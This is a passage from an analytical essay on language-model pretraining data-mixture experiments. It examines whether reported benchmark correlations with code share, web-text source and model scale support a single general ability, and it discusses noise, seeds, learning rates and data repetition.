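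The average for the whole commonsense category is more convincing. It correlates with the share of code at −0.86 in the smaller models and −0.98 in the larger ones. Since web text fell as code rose, we can't tell which change caused the decline. But a general decline would be consistent with the models having a single general ability, because noise could explain the few scores that seemed to rise.

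The strongest sign of an opposite effect is in science, where the larger models' average score after instruction training has a correlation of 0.73 with the share of code. This correlation barely passes the significance threshold before correction for multiple tests, and it is one of 16, covering four categories, two model sizes and two training stages. The study's mix of positive and negative correlations with code is therefore weaker evidence against a single ability than it appears.

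### What negative coherence means

The researchers also measured whether benchmarks in the same category respond alike to changes in data. For each pair of benchmarks, they correlated the scores across the nine mixtures, then averaged these correlations to get the category's coherence. If data affected scores only through a single ability, every pair should correlate positively, apart from noise.

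Coherence was negative for commonsense and semantic understanding at both model sizes. The researchers describe this as competition, in which data that improves scores on one benchmark often lowers scores on related ones. That is true of some pairs, but the average pairwise correlation among *k* benchmarks can't be lower than −1/(*k* − 1), which is about −0.17 for the seven commonsense benchmarks. Seven benchmarks can't all move strongly against each other, because two that move against a third tend to move together. A negative average therefore means that the scores hardly agree overall, not that most pairs strongly conflict.

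Noise could produce a result like this, because it pulls correlations toward zero. If two scores reflected the same ability but half the variance in each came from independent noise, they would correlate at only 0.5. With enough noise, nine mixtures could easily give a slightly negative average correlation.

HellaSwag scores before and after instruction training correlate at 0.99 for both model sizes, which suggests that the differences in scores are not just noise in the test. But instruction training starts from the pretrained model, so a lucky or unlucky pretraining run would affect both scores. Only repeated pretraining runs can rule that out.

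### A reversal that depends on very few questions

The most striking result in *The Magic Correlations* comes from comparing two sources of web text. The table shows how many points higher the models scored with FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, than with the less filtered RefinedWeb.

| Category | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | −0.9 | −0.7 |
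| Science | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Inference | +5.0 | −4.4 |
| Semantic understanding | +1.0 | −1.3 |

Educational text helped the smaller models with inference but harmed the larger ones. The researchers conclude that experiments on small models can mislead developers. They may be right in general, but this example is weak evidence for it.

The reversal could come almost entirely from CB, one of the four inference benchmarks, which has only 56 questions but makes up a quarter of the average. Answering 11 more questions correctly on CB would raise the category average by about 5 points, and answering 10 fewer correctly would lower it by about 4.5.

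The models also weren't very good at inference. After instruction training, the larger ones averaged 43% to 44%, while guessing would give about 42%. In the results table, the models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 0.9 points higher than those trained on RefinedWeb, although the paper says the reversal persists at this stage.

The changes in science and commonsense are smaller but more interesting, because each has the same sign at both model sizes. Educational text seems to help with science and slightly harm commonsense. If repeated runs confirmed this, a single ability couldn't explain these opposite changes at either size.

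### What repeated runs would add

*The Magic Correlations* doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds. If increasing code from 25% to 45% really raises SIQA by 1 point, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the study's three runs at each share would give a standard error of about 0.8 points for the difference, even after removing the effect of the web source. Five seeds for each mixture would reduce the standard error to less than 0.4 points, and the gain would usually be detectable.

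Yamaguchi and colleagues used about 1.07 trillion tokens for their main experiments at 3 billion parameters, so they could rerun only one important comparison, with three seeds. The gain from bracket training appeared again, but the models' ability to repeat earlier text improved in only two of the three pairs.

Comparing the last saved versions (checkpoints) of a single model is a way to estimate noise with less compute. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying the starting values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single model. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of one model's last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points. A team that can train only one model per mixture could therefore at least report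 how much its scores fluctuate near the end of training.

Heineman and colleagues divide the spread of scores between models by this fluctuation to get a signal-to-noise ratio. Benchmarks differ in how well small models' scores predict which training data will be better for a larger model, and the ratio accounts for about 63% of those differences. Benchmarks with a low ratio would also be poor choices for a proportionality test, because the effects measured on them would be consistent with almost any theory.

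Magnusson and colleagues have released models suited to such a test. Their training data includes the Dolma corpus in its original form, without code, and without both code and mathematics. Each version has three complete runs at one billion parameters. These are enough mixtures for VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test without loadings. A researcher would only have to add programming and mathematics benchmarks, preferably scored by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, since the models are too small to solve many problems.

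Training settings are another source of error, and repeating runs with the same settings doesn't reveal it. One such setting is the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the parameters. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on two versions of DCLM and found that a slightly higher learning rate changed which version was better.

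They explain that each step has a useful effect proportional to the learning rate *η* and a side effect proportional to *η*². Suppose dataset A lowers the loss by 3*η* − 20*η*² and dataset B by 2*η* − 5*η*². A is better at *η* = 0.05 (0.10 against about 0.09), but B is better at *η* = 0.1 (0.15 against 0.10). An ablation that uses the same learning rate for every mixture may therefore make one mixture look better only because of the rate chosen.

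Wang and colleagues found that very low learning rates largely solved this problem. At these rates, the rankings from a model with 125 million parameters correlated at more than 0.95, across 23 datasets, with those from a carefully tuned model with a billion. But under the strict one-ability account, poor settings can't explain opposite effects on different tasks. If every task depends on one ability, a bad learning rate should make the model worse at all of them.

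### Whether unevenness shrinks as models grow

A small model may learn only surface patterns from code, while a larger one has the capacity to learn methods that also work on other tasks. If so, a change in training data should affect different tasks more evenly as models grow.

*The Magic Correlations* gives this idea some support. The coherence of the four science benchmarks rose from 0.24 at 240 million parameters to 0.50 at a billion, and from −0.19 to 0.17 after instruction training. The researchers suggest that larger models develop more unified ways of reasoning.

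The increase is uncertain, because each coherence is an average of only six correlations across nine mixtures. Even if those six were independent, the standard error of the rise from 0.24 to 0.50 would be about 0.17, so chance could produce it fairly easily. Larger models may also just score further above guessing, which would make their results less noisy and raise the correlations without any change in how they reason. Finally, the text says that the larger models trained on 52 billion tokens and the smaller ones on 12 billion, so longer training could have contributed. (The listed settings imply about 210 billion tokens for both.)

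Other experiments suggest that the unevenness persists in larger models. *Domain2Vec* (2025) mixed ordinary web text with a more knowledge-heavy corpus in six proportions and measured loss on 20 kinds of text. The best proportions varied widely between the kinds of text. For any one kind, the mixtures ranked in almost the same order at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. If the differences came from the smaller model's inability to generalize, the rankings for the various kinds of text should have been more alike in the model about 19 times as large.

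The trade-off between programming and other skills also appears in larger models. Aryabumi and colleagues still found it at 2.8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues found that standalone code slightly reduced performance on everyday reasoning in their largest model. When Li and colleagues repeated their comparison at 8 billion parameters, the heuristic mixture again did better than the uniform one on code and mathematics and worse on general tasks.

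Some effects seem to change with model size, but not always as the defense predicts. In *The Magic Correlations*, the correlation between MNLI performance and the share of code in the training data was 0.12 in the smaller models and −0.68 in the larger ones. The difference isn't statistically significant, but if it's real, the larger models were more sensitive to the choice of data.

Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two datasets would give better results at a billion parameters. Across many datasets, the predictions were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors came from noise and others from real reversals in the ranking, and the researchers found it hard to tell the two apart. According to *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), some methods for choosing data mixtures assume that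 the ranking of mixtures stays the same at every scale, while others allow the best mixture to change with scale.

Results can also reverse between small and large experiments because data is repeated. A dataset with *n* tokens that makes up a share *h* of a training run with *T* tokens appears *Th*/*n* times. If a billion tokens of good mathematics make up 10% of the mixture, a run of 10 billion tokens uses them once, but a run of 160 billion uses them 16 times. Earlier research found that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for about four passes, after which further repetition helps less.

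In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) used short training runs to predict the best balance of Wikipedia articles and web text for a longer run of a model with 1.17 billion parameters. The prediction was wrong by 85 percentage points. When they shrank the Wikipedia dataset along with the training run, so that the number of repetitions stayed the same, the error fell to 10 points. The model was the same size in both comparisons, so a reversal between a small experiment and a large one doesn't necessarily mean that larger models generalize differently.

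### What these experiments leave unknown about frontier models

The models in these ablations are far smaller than the strongest commercial ones and train on much less data. Li and colleagues used 50 billion tokens for each of their reference mixtures, while commercial pretraining often uses several hundred times as many. *MergeMix* (2026) tested a larger model, with 16 billion parameters, and found that a mixture tuned on an 8-billion-parameter model worked better on the larger model than a hand-tuned one. This result doesn't show whether the mixture's effects became more even across benchmarks.

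Developers probably have better evidence than they publish, but perhaps little of it comes from full-size models. Wang and colleagues write that data teams at the leading companies routinely use small models to choose training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers tested each new source on smaller models and shorter runs. Half of the data in each test came from the mixture used in their previous large run, and half came from the new source. Such tests can reveal a harmful dataset, but they can't show what the source would do at a much smaller share of a full-size run.

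The public experiments therefore can't show whether adding code to a frontier model's pretraining would raise its general ability, or whether later reinforcement learning would spread the benefit to other tasks. Gains might become even at sizes that nobody has tested publicly, but anyone who relies on that possibility should say roughly how large the model has to be. Researchers could then repeat one ablation at several sizes, with the same number of repetitions and several seeds at each, and check whether the effects come closer to the loadings as the models grow.
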